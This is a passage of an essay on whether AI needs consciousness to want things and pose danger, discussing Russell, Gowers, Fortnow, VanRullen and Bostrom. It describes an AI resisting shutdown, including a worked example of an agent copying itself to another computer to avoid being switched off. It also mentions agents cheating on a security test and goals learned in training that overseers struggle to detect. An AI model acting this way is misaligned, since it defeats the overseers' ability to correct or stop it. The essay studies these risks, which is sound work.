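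A more important limit for the question about AI is that the rat experiments separate "wanting" from pleasure but not from feeling. A craving is a feeling, and often an unpleasant one. The Parkinson's patients experience intense and disturbing urges, so they feel desire even if they get little pleasure from satisfying it. Nobody knows what the rats felt while the current was on. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the theory that pleasure is the essence of desire than against the idea that wanting has to be felt.

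### Faces that nobody noticed

People can at least report what they feel. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, used such reports to look for reactions that change behaviour without entering awareness. They asked 39 students how thirsty they were, then had them judge whether each face on a screen was male or female. These faces were neutral, but each came after a hidden face that appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice. The hidden faces were neutral for the first eight rounds. For the next eight, each student was shown only happy, only angry or only neutral hidden faces.

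The students then received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink and could pour and drink as much as they liked. A concealed scale recorded the amounts. They also rated their mood, either just before or just after the drink. In a later test of whether they could recognise the hidden faces, the students chose correctly 51.6% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The table gives the researchers' estimates for a student one standard deviation thirstier than average.

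| Hidden faces | Poured (ml) | Drank (ml) | Mood, from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 | 12 | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 | 29 | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 | 46 | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after being shown happy faces as after angry ones. Their mood ratings didn't rise with the amount they drank, and if anything fell slightly, though too little to mean much. The faces made no significant difference to students who weren't thirsty. Winkielman and colleagues think the faces raised or lowered the attraction the drink already had, so they had little effect on students who didn't want a drink.

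In a second study, 29 students took a single sip and then rated the drink. Thirsty students who did this straight after seeing the faces would pay about 38 cents for a can if the faces were happy and about 10 cents if they were angry. They did not rate the drink as more delicious or sweeter after happy faces, which fits Berridge's separation of wanting from liking. The faces again had no reliable effect on mood, measured with a questionnaire of 20 mood words.

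These differences are striking, but the samples were small. In the first study, only about 13 students saw each kind of face before the drink, and not all of them were thirsty. The effect also disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure in the same session with the opposite kind of face, perhaps because the students had become used to the flashes. Winkielman and colleagues also acknowledged that finding no change in mood is never conclusive, because their questions might have missed one.

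Even taken at face value, the results don't show an unfelt desire for the drink. The students knew they were thirsty, since they had just said so. In the second study, thirsty students also reported wanting more of the drink after happy faces, about half a cup compared with one or two sips after angry ones. Their reported wanting changed along with the price they would pay. They apparently didn't feel their reaction to the faces. The study is therefore evidence that an unfelt process can strengthen or weaken a pursuit, but it doesn't show that a whole pursuit can go on unfelt.

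Berridge reports that, under some conditions, cocaine users will work for an infusion of cocaine and choose it over salt water even when the dose is too low for them to feel any pleasure or arousal. They may still feel an urge while choosing, but they can't detect the effect of the drug that keeps them choosing it.

Some scientists, including Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies how brains respond to threats, reject Berridge's way of describing such results. LeDoux holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, and that the best evidence for one is what a person says. When a rat freezes at a sound it associates with shocks, he now says that it is detecting a threat and defending itself, not that it is afraid. Berridge answers that people may define emotion as feeling, but they can't learn from a definition whether the process that changes behaviour needs the feeling. LeDoux still expects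 the rat to freeze. Similarly, someone who follows him and refuses to say that an unfeeling AI "wants" anything has made no prediction about what the AI will do.

The people in all these experiments were conscious, and the rats very probably were too, which is a limit that larger samples wouldn't remove. A man can drive home while thinking about something else, but it doesn't follow that someone who had never been conscious could have learned to drive. The experiments can't rule out that an animal has to feel at some point in its life to develop any pursuits, even if a particular pursuit can then run without feeling. The case against step 2 as a general claim therefore still rests mainly on machines such as the chess engine. The experiments do weaken a narrower defence of step 2, which says animals show that feeling has to guide every stage of a pursuit.

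Even if step 2 is true and pursuing goals requires feeling, the right conclusion about an AI that pursued goals would be that it had feelings, not that it was safe. The argument is reassuring only if people are more confident that AI feels nothing than they could be, from its behaviour, that it pursues goals. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such confidence is justified. Its model combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which theories one favours. The paper presents this spread as a sign of how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate of how likely such models are to be conscious.

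### Whether real goals need a life at stake

A more radical objection is that the chess engine never had a goal of its own. Nothing is good or bad for the engine. Losing doesn't threaten its existence, and if a programmer reversed the scores, it would play to lose just as efficiently. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is different, because it would fall apart without energy. Its goal comes from its own need to keep going. On this view, only something that must act to go on existing can have real goals, and everything else gets its goals from the people who made it.

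This is the strongest version of the thought behind step 2. It explains why the thermostat's goal seemed to be its owner's, and it doesn't depend on any theory about which brain processes produce pleasure. It also gives feeling a function, since an animal senses how its body is doing through hunger and pain. But the view might imply that machines with nothing at stake will behave differently from living things, in ways that make them safer, or it might only imply that "goal" is the wrong word for what they have.

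Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made a claim of the first kind in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits it can survive. Man and Damasio complained that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out whose goals those are. They proposed robots made of soft, sensor-filled materials, which would have to look after their own condition. They expected such robots to have something equivalent to feelings and to function better across a range of environments.

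Engineers could test the second expectation by building similar robots with and without this kind of self-regulation and putting both in unfamiliar places. If Man and Damasio are right, the robots without it would do worse, but that wouldn't mean they had stopped pursuing goals. Their proposal also fits poorly with the reassurance. They think a machine could acquire motives of its own if engineers gave it something to lose, so they can't accept that being a machine is enough to rule out wanting. The central goal they would give it is self-preservation, which is one of the goals that people who worry about AI would least like it to have.

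It is unclear how much of a body this requires. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, so it already regulates one part of its own condition. A defender of the view can say that a flat battery does the machine no harm, because it will work just as well once recharged, whereas a starved animal stays dead. That difference is real, but it doesn't affect whether the vacuum cleaner gets back to its charger or finds a way round a chair in its path.

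The biologist Johannes Jaeger has argued that only organisms are true agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), he argued that living things can set their own goals because they continually manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm gets both its target and its surroundings from someone outside. He added that an organism's body and its information processing are inseparable, while engineers deliberately keep software apart from hardware. He also argued that organisms live in a "large" world, where most problems are not clearly defined, and algorithms in a "small" one, where somebody has already defined the problem.

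Jaeger's point about where goals come from has no bearing on how well a system pursues them. A mercenary fighting for a cause that someone else chose can still be dangerous. Jaeger's point about large and small worlds does concern competence, since it implies that algorithms will fail at problems nobody has defined for them. If that is true, it is a good reason to doubt that an AI could take control of anything as untidy as human society, and Jaeger himself concludes that attention should go to the dangers of narrow AI tools. But researchers can test the claim by giving language model agents badly defined work, without needing to know whether the agents are alive.

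The neuroscientist Anil Seth is a prominent defender of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being alive. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argued that brains, unlike computers, have no clean division between the program and the material that runs it, and that experience may come from the way the brain constantly predicts and controls the state of the body. If he is right, an AI running on ordinary computer chips would have no experiences, however intelligent it became.

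Seth's argument may be the best support for step 1, but it concerns consciousness and places no limit on what an unconscious system can do. He warns against assuming that intelligence and consciousness must go together just because they do in people. He is also a co-author of the report by Chandaria and colleagues, which treats the two as separable in principle, although not every author shares all its views. Chandaria and colleagues add that many features theorists take as signs of consciousness are also useful for general intelligence, so on some theories a more capable AI would be a stronger candidate for being conscious. On Seth's own view, an AI could become steadily more capable without ever feeling anything, so biological naturalism gives no reason to expect it to be harmless.

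### Rao's comparison with ghosts

The writer Venkatesh Rao goes further than these critics in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He accepts that AI brings ordinary engineering risks, such as efficient killer drones or a faulty software update that causes a pile-up of cars, but he compares the fear that AI is dangerous in a way that bridges and chemicals are not to a fear of ghosts. He thinks this fear depends on giving machines enlarged versions of traits such as sentience, intentionality and general intelligence. In his view, people define these traits so badly in everyday debate that claims about them are neither true nor false.

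One of his examples is the habit of measuring intelligence by how many moves ahead a system can look. People see a program that looks further ahead than any human Go player and imagine an intelligence that exceeds ours in everything. Rao replies that, by this standard, a printed bus timetable looks a thousand moves ahead and is cleverer than anyone who can't memorise it. Rao is right that skill at one game doesn't establish skill at everything. But the comparison leaves out the feature that matters for goal pursuit, which is that a Go program changes its move when its opponent does something unexpected. A printed timetable stays the same even when a road closes.

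Rao thinks that talk of superintelligence makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the system. He suggests that this may require a definite location, a boundary between the system and the world, and a body that it seeks to protect. His main example then of an AI without these was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He argued that text scraped from the internet is too jumbled to be about a world in the way a baby's sights and sounds are. He granted that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, might have had a very limited kind of experience.

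Rao's complaint about vague words is often fair, but it doesn't apply to functional goal pursuit. He says himself that a thermostat holding a set temperature has a kind of intentionality simple enough to make sense. People can state the fear of AI in the same simple terms, without mentioning sentience. Rao would answer that people go from talking about thermostats to talking about inscrutable gods while using the same word for both. They sometimes do, and anyone who argues that AI is dangerous should explain what lies between the two. A chess engine, which needs no experiences to play, is already some way beyond a thermostat.

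To his credit, Rao also makes a testable prediction. He allows that a system trained on a jumble of text might be dangerous, but in the way that a deranged person who attacks a passer-by with a brick is dangerous. He doesn't expect such training to support agent-like behaviour beyond the human level. If he is right, language model agents should break down on tasks that demand long, coherent effort in the real world. People can check this by watching them work, and an agent that sustained such effort would refute the prediction even if it had no subjective experience.

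Rao admits that controlling the goals of robots with richer training might make sense as a distinct problem, but he rates the chance of reaching that point as about equal to the chance that ghosts are real. In a comment, a reader asked him about a robot that could understand its situation, make plans, change them when they failed and invent new technology. Did Rao think that nobody would ever build it, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to? Rao doesn't answer this in his essay. The first and third possibilities concern what people will build and what the robot could do, not what it would feel. The answer to the second depends on whether the reader used "want" to mean what the robot would feel or what it would do.

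## The reply that consciousness makes no difference to the danger

You may not need to know whether a machine feels anything to predict what it will do. Stuart Russell defended this view with a thought experiment in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagined handing you a program and asking whether it threatens humanity. You study the code and find that the program will devise and carry out a plan that will wipe out the human race, just as a chess program devises and carries out a plan to beat you. Russell then tells you that running the code also creates a form of consciousness. He argued that this "makes absolutely no difference" to your prediction, because you based it on the code, which hasn't changed.

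Russell was mainly answering people who think a machine becomes dangerous by becoming conscious. In the New York Times, Russell (2019) dismissed the Hollywood plot in which a humanoid robot gains consciousness and decides to hate humans. He worries instead about machines that use more information and look further into the future than people can. He partly agrees with Andreessen, having written that machines "have no objectives of their own" and that people supply them. The two men disagree about whether a machine with an objective supplied by people is safe. Russell's view seems to have changed little since. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, a profile from August 2026, he thinks the biggest challenge is how people have been thinking about the machines, rather than the machines' opinion of people.

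### The argument in symbols

Let *C* stand for the program's code together with all the inputs it receives while running. Let *B* stand for the behaviour in question, here carrying out the plan, and *E* for the machine's having experiences. Russell's claim is then

P(*B* | *C*, *E*) = P(*B* | *C*)

The left side is the probability of the behaviour given the code, the inputs and the experience. The right side leaves out the experience, and the two are equal.

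The equation is easiest to justify for a program that involves no chance. The code and inputs then settle what the program does, so P(*B* | *C*) is either 1 or 0, and further information, such as whether the program is conscious, can't change it. Language models usually involve chance, because the software around them picks each word at random from the likely ones, giving more weight to likelier words. To justify the equation for these models, one can either treat the random numbers as inputs, which makes the outcome certain again, or assume that experience doesn't change the odds of each word being picked.

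Russell's example is about learning that a machine is conscious, whereas the reassurance relies on learning that it isn't. The equation covers both cases, because P(*B* | *C*) is an average of the probability if the machine has experiences and the probability if it has none, weighted by how likely each is. If one of those two probabilities equals the average, so must the other. Learning that the program feels nothing should therefore not reassure someone who has read the code and found the plan.

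All this assumes that the machine runs as its code specifies. That would be false if a chip were faulty, or if a conscious mind somehow acted on the circuits from outside, as some philosophers believe the human mind acts on the brain. Such a mind would make some circuits switch in violation of the laws of electronics. Predictions made from the code might then be wrong, and engineers could look for the violations as they look for other hardware errors.

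The equation allows for experience to have effects. Suppose a scientist with a complete map of your brain has correctly predicted that you will pull your hand off a hot stove. Hearing that the stove hurts won't improve her prediction, but the pain may still help move your hand, since her map may already include whatever pain is. Similarly, if a program's experiences consist of some of its computations, anyone who has traced all the computations has already accounted for the experiences.

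### When nobody can read the code

The reader in Russell's story can work out the program's plan from its code. Nobody can do this with a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. People know only how the model has behaved so far and something about how its developers built it. Learning whether it is conscious might therefore give them a clue to what the program is like.

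Suppose 100 programs would all have passed the tests a company has run, and you have no idea which of them the company has. Ten of the 100 would cause a catastrophe, so you put the danger at 10%. Twenty would be conscious. If only one of those 20 is dangerous, learning that the company's program is conscious lowers your estimate to 5%. If six of the 20 are dangerous, your estimate rises to 30%. Either way, your estimate changes because you have narrowed down which program the company has, even though each program would still behave the same.

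A defender of the reassurance can use this. If six of the conscious programs are dangerous, then only four of the 80 unconscious ones are, and learning that the program feels nothing cuts your estimate from 10% to 5%. So a lack of feeling could be evidence of safety, even though it makes no difference once the code is known. But the defender would have to show that dangerous programs are more common among the conscious ones, which takes more than pointing out that AI is a machine. The evidence also becomes less useful as testers learn more about what the program does.

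### Missiles, viruses and chess programs

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made Russell's point with a real example, a heat-seeking missile, in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He argued that the missile's flight is most simply explained by its having the goal of hitting its target, and that a person being chased by one would not be reassured by the thought that machines can't have goals. The missile steers by signals from its target, much like the torpedo in Rosenblueth and colleagues' account.

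In *Nature* in 2016, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies used viruses as an example of something dangerous that has neither consciousness nor intelligence. He noted that Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking never mentioned consciousness in their warnings about AI, and that in news articles it was nearly always the journalist who brought it up. He suggested that people find it hard to imagine anything doing something as complicated as taking over the world without conscious thought. He worried that the public would come to judge an AI dangerous or safe purely by whether it was conscious. Viruses also somewhat weaken Andreessen's argument from life, since they can kill millions of people and some people don't count them as alive. Andreessen could answer that viruses, unlike AI, are products of evolution.

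In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue surpassed the best human players without needing to be conscious. They added a theoretical example called AIXI, an equation that defines an ideal decision-maker. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because it needs unlimited computing power, but its definition covers every kind of planning and has no step that involves experience. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a machine people can actually build has to take shortcuts, and that consciousness might be one of them, but they doubt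 it is the only one available. Birds grind their food with stones in a gizzard, while mammals chew it with teeth, and they expect that machines could similarly find another way to do the work that feelings do in people.

They also compared thinking with sneezing. If someone could build a body with no brain and send the right nerve signals to its muscles, the body would go through all the motions of a sneeze and feel nothing. This illustrates well how an action can happen without the feeling that usually accompanies it. But a sneeze is a reflex, and few people doubt that reflexes can happen without feeling. Deep Blue is better evidence, because it chose its moves by looking ahead.

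Russell gives the everyday example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They are typically designed to maximise the chance that a user clicks, and he argues that they learn to change users' minds to get more clicks, although they aren't particularly intelligent. He blames this for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. That is a very large claim, but a reader can reject it and still accept that a program with no feelings can affect people in ways its makers didn't plan.

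The table compares what each example establishes.

| Example | Used by | Adjusts its actions to reach an outcome | Does great harm | Nobody intended the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile | Tegmark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virus | Davies | Mostly over generations | Yes | Usually |
| Deep Blue | Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | No | No harm done |
| Social media algorithm | Russell | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
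| Program that ends humanity | Russell | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Not stated |

None of the real machines clearly has all three properties. The missile is deadly because people designed it to kill and somebody fired it, so it isn't dangerous of its own accord, which is the kind of danger the reassurance is about. But together the examples show that each property can occur without feeling, or at least in things that hardly anyone believes have feelings. Anyone who says the three can't occur together without feeling would need to explain what feeling adds to the combination.

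### How Gowers changed his mind

The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers once relied on this reassurance. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalled a three-hour conversation that he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025. His main argument then was that an AI could only want to kill us all if it had wants, and that it wasn't clear AI had any. The recording never appeared. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky did and offered arguments that didn't interest Yudkowsky.

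He now calls these "layer-1" arguments, meaning ones that come to mind when a person first considers an issue and that have standard answers. He doesn't claim the answers are final, since there are replies to them and replies to those. He also doesn't try to persuade anyone of a particular level of risk. In his October 2026 essay he says he is far too uncertain for that, and until recently he worried more about climate change.

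Part of the change was in what he means by a want. As Cheung reports, Gowers sets aside felt urges and defines wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", which AI systems have as a result of their training. This is close to functional goal pursuit. He then splits the probability of human extinction by AI into three factors, which Cheung writes as

P(doom) = P(*A* | *K*, *W*) × P(*K* | *W*) × P(*W*)

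Here *W* stands for AI having wants, *K* for its wanting us dead, and *A* for its being able to kill us. Gowers puts P(*W*) at "basically 100%", so the danger depends on the other two factors. To take invented numbers, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will want to kill us, and a 20% chance that it could if it wanted to, gets a 2% chance of extinction. Someone who puts both at 50% gets 25%.

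The formula also helps to explain what was wrong with his earlier argument. Suppose that *W* meant felt desire, and that P(*W*) was 5%. The product would then be 5% at most, which looks comforting. But the formula would no longer cover every way in which AI could cause extinction, because an AI without felt desire might also do it. The complete version is

P(doom) = P(doom | *W*) × P(*W*) + P(doom | not *W*) × P(not *W*)

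A person can drop the second part only by assuming that nothing without wants could kill everyone. If "wants" means felt desire, that assumption combines steps 2 and 3 of the reassurance. Gowers's new definition makes it much more reasonable to drop the second part. Doing so still isn't completely safe, because of cases like the model that merely continues a story about a villain.

His formula now depends almost entirely on *K*, which needs careful reading. The paperclip maker doesn't seek anyone's death for its own sake. If it took people apart for their atoms, one could say that it wanted to kill them as a means to more paperclips. It would be odd to say that if it killed them with factory fumes and its plan took no account of people, but they would still die. To include such cases, *K* has to mean something like "pursues an outcome that would kill us".

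P(*W*) may also not be so close to 1. Cheung argues that developers train a model with a reward, which makes it very good at getting the reward, so in this sense the model wants it. This doesn't quite follow, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards, and a trained model might keep up that behaviour when it no longer earns any. A dog that learned to fetch for biscuits may go on fetching when the biscuits stop. Gowers also relies on observed behaviour, especially the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat on a security test. This kind of evidence is better suited to the question because it can show whether a system changes its methods to reach the same result.

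### Fortnow's objection to "as if" wanting

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects this way of talking. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog, Computational Complexity, he called their argument subtle. He says they argue in their third chapter that AI doesn't have wants of its own but that people can reason about it as though it does. He complains that in the following chapters they go "all in" and treat a superintelligence as having preferences and acting in its own interest.

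Fortnow describes a computer as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes to a memory and produces output. He says such a machine doesn't want anything. He grants that it can be impossible to understand. By Rice's theorem, no general method can tell from a program's code whether its output will have a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. But he thinks people mistake this complexity for agency. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he says, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency", and treating it as an agent replaces a mechanism with a metaphor.

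Much of this is compatible with what Gowers says. His definition explicitly covers behaviour that results from training, so goal-directed behaviour of that kind is a want in his sense, whoever is responsible for it. A system can also follow instructions and pursue a goal at the same time, as a chess engine does. One reader asked Fortnow in a comment whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation, and suggested that if they don't, computation can produce beings that at least strongly appear to have desires.

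Rice's theorem also partly weakens his argument. When people can't predict a program by tracing its instructions, they have more reason to predict it by its apparent goals, as Dennett recommended for chess computers. A commenter made roughly this point. The theorem doesn't count against Russell's thought experiment, which only requires that somebody has understood one particular program.

Saying that something acts "as if" it wants things can be mathematically precise. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell explained why to the physicist Sean Carroll, using pizza. Suppose you prefer sausage to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple. You would pay a little to swap a plain pizza for sausage, pay again for pineapple, and pay a third time to get back to plain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices avoid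 this kind of circle, and meet a few other conditions of consistency, chooses as if maximising a number called utility. The chooser doesn't need to have the number in mind. Russell gives the example of the eyelid shutting when a finger comes near the eye, which is rational even though the brain hasn't calculated how bad a poked eye would be.

The theorem's conditions don't involve feelings, so it applies to machines as well as people. But Russell told Carroll that neither humans nor machines fully meet those conditions, because finding the best action would often take longer than the life of the universe. Describing a system in terms of utility is therefore an approximation, and someone has to check how good it is for that particular system.

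Fortnow has a stronger objection to how far Yudkowsky and Soares take the idea. Calling a system an agent in one respect can tempt people to assume it has the other usual traits of an agent. A chess engine acts as if it wants to win, but it doesn't follow that it acts as if it wants to stay switched on. Each supposed want needs its own evidence, or an argument that it follows from another.

Soares discussed where such wants come from in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post written when AI was still poor at large projects. He claimed that being poor at long tasks and showing little want-like behaviour were more or less the same fact. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a system might be very good at identifying which action would produce the most *X* without wanting *X*, and might answer just as well if asked about *Y*. This is a good objection to the idea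 that skill alone brings wants, but it is less reassuring once somebody connects the system to software that carries out each answer and asks again, as in a language model agent. The combination then pursues *X*, even if the part that answers the questions would have served *Y* equally well.

### If dangerous abilities need consciousness

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), VanRullen, a French researcher who works on both brains and AI, quotes Russell's thought experiment and agrees with it as a first approximation. He treats intelligence and consciousness as separate scales and thinks the danger rises with intelligence. He imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious without making it more intelligent. He says the AI would then be a conscious being about as intelligent as a cockroach, a mouse or perhaps a parrot, and that it is hard to see how such a being would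 end the world. His estimate of the intelligence of 2025 AI now looks too low, but the argument also applies to more capable systems, since the wand wouldn't increase their capabilities either.

He then asks whether the two scales might be connected in practice. Some abilities may be impossible, or much harder, without consciousness. He calls this "conscious supremacy", a term borrowed from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi, who used it in a slightly different sense. These abilities might include general reasoning, forming concepts, monitoring one's own thinking, and connecting words with what one sees and does. If advanced AI needs some of them, companies that simply enlarge their present models will get stuck until they build conscious machines, knowingly or not. Consciousness and danger would then go together, though the danger would still come from the abilities.

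The best way to defend the reassurance against Russell's argument is to claim that an AI can't be dangerous without abilities that require consciousness, and that no machine can be conscious. If both claims are true, no machine can be dangerous in this way. This argument is valid, and it doesn't contradict Russell's equation, because it implies that nobody will ever write the program he imagines unless it is conscious.

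The argument is weak because it relies on predictions about what unconscious machines can't do, and AI keeps acquiring abilities. Whenever a system acquires one that was supposed to need consciousness, either the ability didn't need it or the system is conscious. Neither possibility is reassuring. Mathematical reasoning is an example, since it is among the most deliberate kinds of human thinking. According to Gowers, Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer of 2026, straight after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he didn't see much future for the kind of research he liked. Defenders of the argument can always name another ability that they think needs consciousness, but they should name it before a machine has it.

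VanRullen's other possibility is that consciousness would make AI safer. To share another being's feelings, a system presumably has to have feelings, and an AI that could share ours might be less inclined to hurt us. Davies suggested the same in 2016, noting that catching other people's emotions helps restrain humans from behaving badly. VanRullen knew of at least two companies that wanted to build conscious AI partly for this reason.

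If this is right, an AI that feels nothing is more worrying, not less, because it lacks a restraint that most people have. But the evidence for this is thin. VanRullen says only that consciousness could make empathy possible, not that it would produce it. An AI might have experiences quite unlike ours and feel nothing when we suffer. He also notes that conscious humans are responsible for nuclear weapons and global warming.

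He points out that the two possibilities could together prevent catastrophe, if every AI clever enough to be dangerous had to be conscious and every conscious AI cared about people. He calls this "probably wishful thinking". There is no particular reason to expect both conditions to hold.

### Switching off a machine that people think is conscious

Beliefs about consciousness could affect the danger even if consciousness itself doesn't. Suppose a company's engineers find an AI agent behaving strangely and consider shutting it down. They may do so at once if they think it has no experiences, but hesitate if they think it is conscious. Customers who think it is conscious may also protest. The agent will keep running during any delay.

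Russell's equation doesn't rule this out, because it holds the inputs fixed and a shutdown command is an input. The engineers decide whether to send the command based on what they believe, so they would hesitate just as long over an unconscious chatbot that had convinced them it could suffer.

VanRullen discusses a related risk, that people who wrongly believe an AI is conscious might harm themselves or others for the sake of its supposed interests. He names this risk after *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with an AI. In the opposite risk, named after the film *I, Robot*, people might treat a conscious AI as a mindless tool, and an otherwise harmless system might turn on them because they mistreated it. The remedies conflict, since one requires persuading people that an AI only seems conscious and the other requires persuading them that it deserves moral consideration. Nobody can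 yet tell reliably which is true of a given system.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to separate whether an AI is conscious from whether it is dangerous. They hold that conscious AIs would deserve rights and good treatment, but that humanity would still have to stop them from becoming superintelligent. These views are consistent, just as health authorities sometimes isolate a person with a dangerous infection without denying that the patient has feelings. Switching off a program may also be less drastic than it sounds, because engineers can keep a copy and restart it later. Still, people under pressure may not keep the two questions separate, and a company that earns money from a popular AI would have its own reasons to delay acting.

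Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that if companies find ways to make their AIs less likely to be conscious, they should use them. They think this would hardly change the overall danger but would lower the risk of mistreating beings that matter. Even people who fear AI have reason to hope that step 1 of the reassurance is true, because an AI that feels nothing wouldn't suffer when someone switches it off.

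### What follows from the reply

Russell's thought experiment can't be evidence that AI is dangerous, because the danger is one of its premises. The same reasoning applies to a harmless program. If you read a program's code, found that it would only sort holiday photographs, and then heard that it was conscious, you would still expect it to only sort photographs.

The argument does take away one reason for feeling safe, namely that machines feel nothing, although there may be other good reasons. If someone understands how a program works, the program's lack of feeling adds nothing to the case for safety. If nobody does, it adds something only if feeling and danger tend to go together, and nobody has shown that they do.

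Russell also shares Wiener's worry that people will give a machine the wrong objective. He told Carroll that a passenger who asks a driver to go to the airport doesn't want to get there no matter what. If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, a human driver knows not to take a 200-mile detour and arrive an hour after the plane has left. A machine whose only objective is to reach the airport might do that. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which he hopes would make them more deferential and easier to control. The problem and his proposed solution would be the same whether or not the machine was conscious.

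A mistaken objective is also not enough to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that disaster requires neither consciousness nor hostility, but they insist that each later stage needs its own argument. A harmful process would have to affect the real world, spread widely, defeat people's attempts to stop it, and then do damage from which humanity couldn't recover. Someone could accept what Russell says about consciousness, agree with Gowers that AI has wants, and still think extinction very unlikely because they expect people to notice the problem and stop it in time.

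## What a dangerous goal-pursuer has that a chess engine lacks

You can switch off a chess engine one move before it delivers checkmate, and it will do nothing to prevent you. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes this point in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, where he remarks that "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged". If pursuing a goal were enough to make a machine defend itself, chess engines would resist being switched off.

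In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to gather resources and remove whatever stood in their way. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objected that people would then have to fear simple chess programs, which might torture grandmasters to win. Ordinary chess programs don't do this, but another machine could pursue a goal just as they do and be dangerous because of its other properties. One way to find those properties is to ask what someone would have to add to a chess engine to make it dangerous.

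### From a chess engine to something dangerous

A chess engine that plays in an online league from a computer in its owner's office can only output moves, and the league's software rejects illegal ones. To affect anything else, it would need other actions, such as running commands on the computer. That ability alone could let it do damage by accident, for example by deleting the company's accounts to free memory.

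Being able to issue commands wouldn't help the engine protect itself if its search still covered only board positions. It would also need a model of the world that includes the office computer, the program that chooses the moves, and the switch that stops the program. When Nate Soares argued that skill at long tasks goes with wanting, a commenter replied that a chess program won't stop anyone from flipping over the board, because it has no representation of the game as something happening in the real world.

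The engine would also have to plan far enough ahead. If it compares options only by their effects over the next ten seconds, a shutdown tomorrow doesn't lower any option's score. If it plans a month ahead, the period it considers is much more likely to include a shutdown, and slow precautions such as renting a second computer have time to help.

A long plan can still belong to a single task. A game of correspondence chess might last a year, and an engine that planned the whole game might place no value on anything after the last move. An engine whose goal was to win as many games as possible from now on would be different, because every future game would be a reason to keep running and get faster hardware. The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, pointed out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

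Finally, the goal might come from training instead of a programmer. The owner of an ordinary engine can read the value it gives to a queen and change it. The developers of a language model choose which behaviour to reward, but several goals could produce that behaviour during training and lead to different behaviour later. Soares's example is human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and these wants led them to have children. An observer might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes, but humans later invented birth control. A commenter doubted that a careful observer would have made this mistake, since people were already trying to prevent pregnancy in ancient Egypt. That is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people who look for a mismatch between what training rewards and what a system pursues may find it early.

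A learned goal gives the engine no extra reason to resist its owner, but it makes any such reason harder for the owner to detect. None of these additions requires feeling, and most are useful. An agent that maintains a company's servers has to run commands, identify which server it runs on and plan beyond the next minute. It is less clear why anyone would want it to have a goal that continues after the job is done.

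### The off switch in numbers

An instrumental subgoal is something a system pursues only because it helps with another goal. Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar subgoals. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The standard example is staying switched on. As Russell puts it, "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead."

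Suppose an agent has a weekend to sort a company's archive. Finishing is worth 1 and not finishing is worth 0. There is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch the agent off before it finishes. The agent could prevent this by copying itself to another computer, but the lost time would reduce the value of the outcome by 0.05.

- Allowing shutdown is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.
- Preventing shutdown is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

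A planner that picks the higher number will prevent the shutdown, even though its calculation contains no term for survival or fear of death. If *p* is the chance of being switched off and *c* is the share of the expected result the agent gives up to prevent it, prevention is better whenever *p* is greater than *c*, so here even a 6% chance of shutdown would be enough. The same comparison applies whether the agent is sorting an archive or curing a disease, which is why Bostrom expected many different goals to lead to the same subgoal.

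Small changes to the example reverse the result, as the table shows.

| Situation | Allow shutdown | Prevent shutdown | The planner will |
|---|---|---|---|
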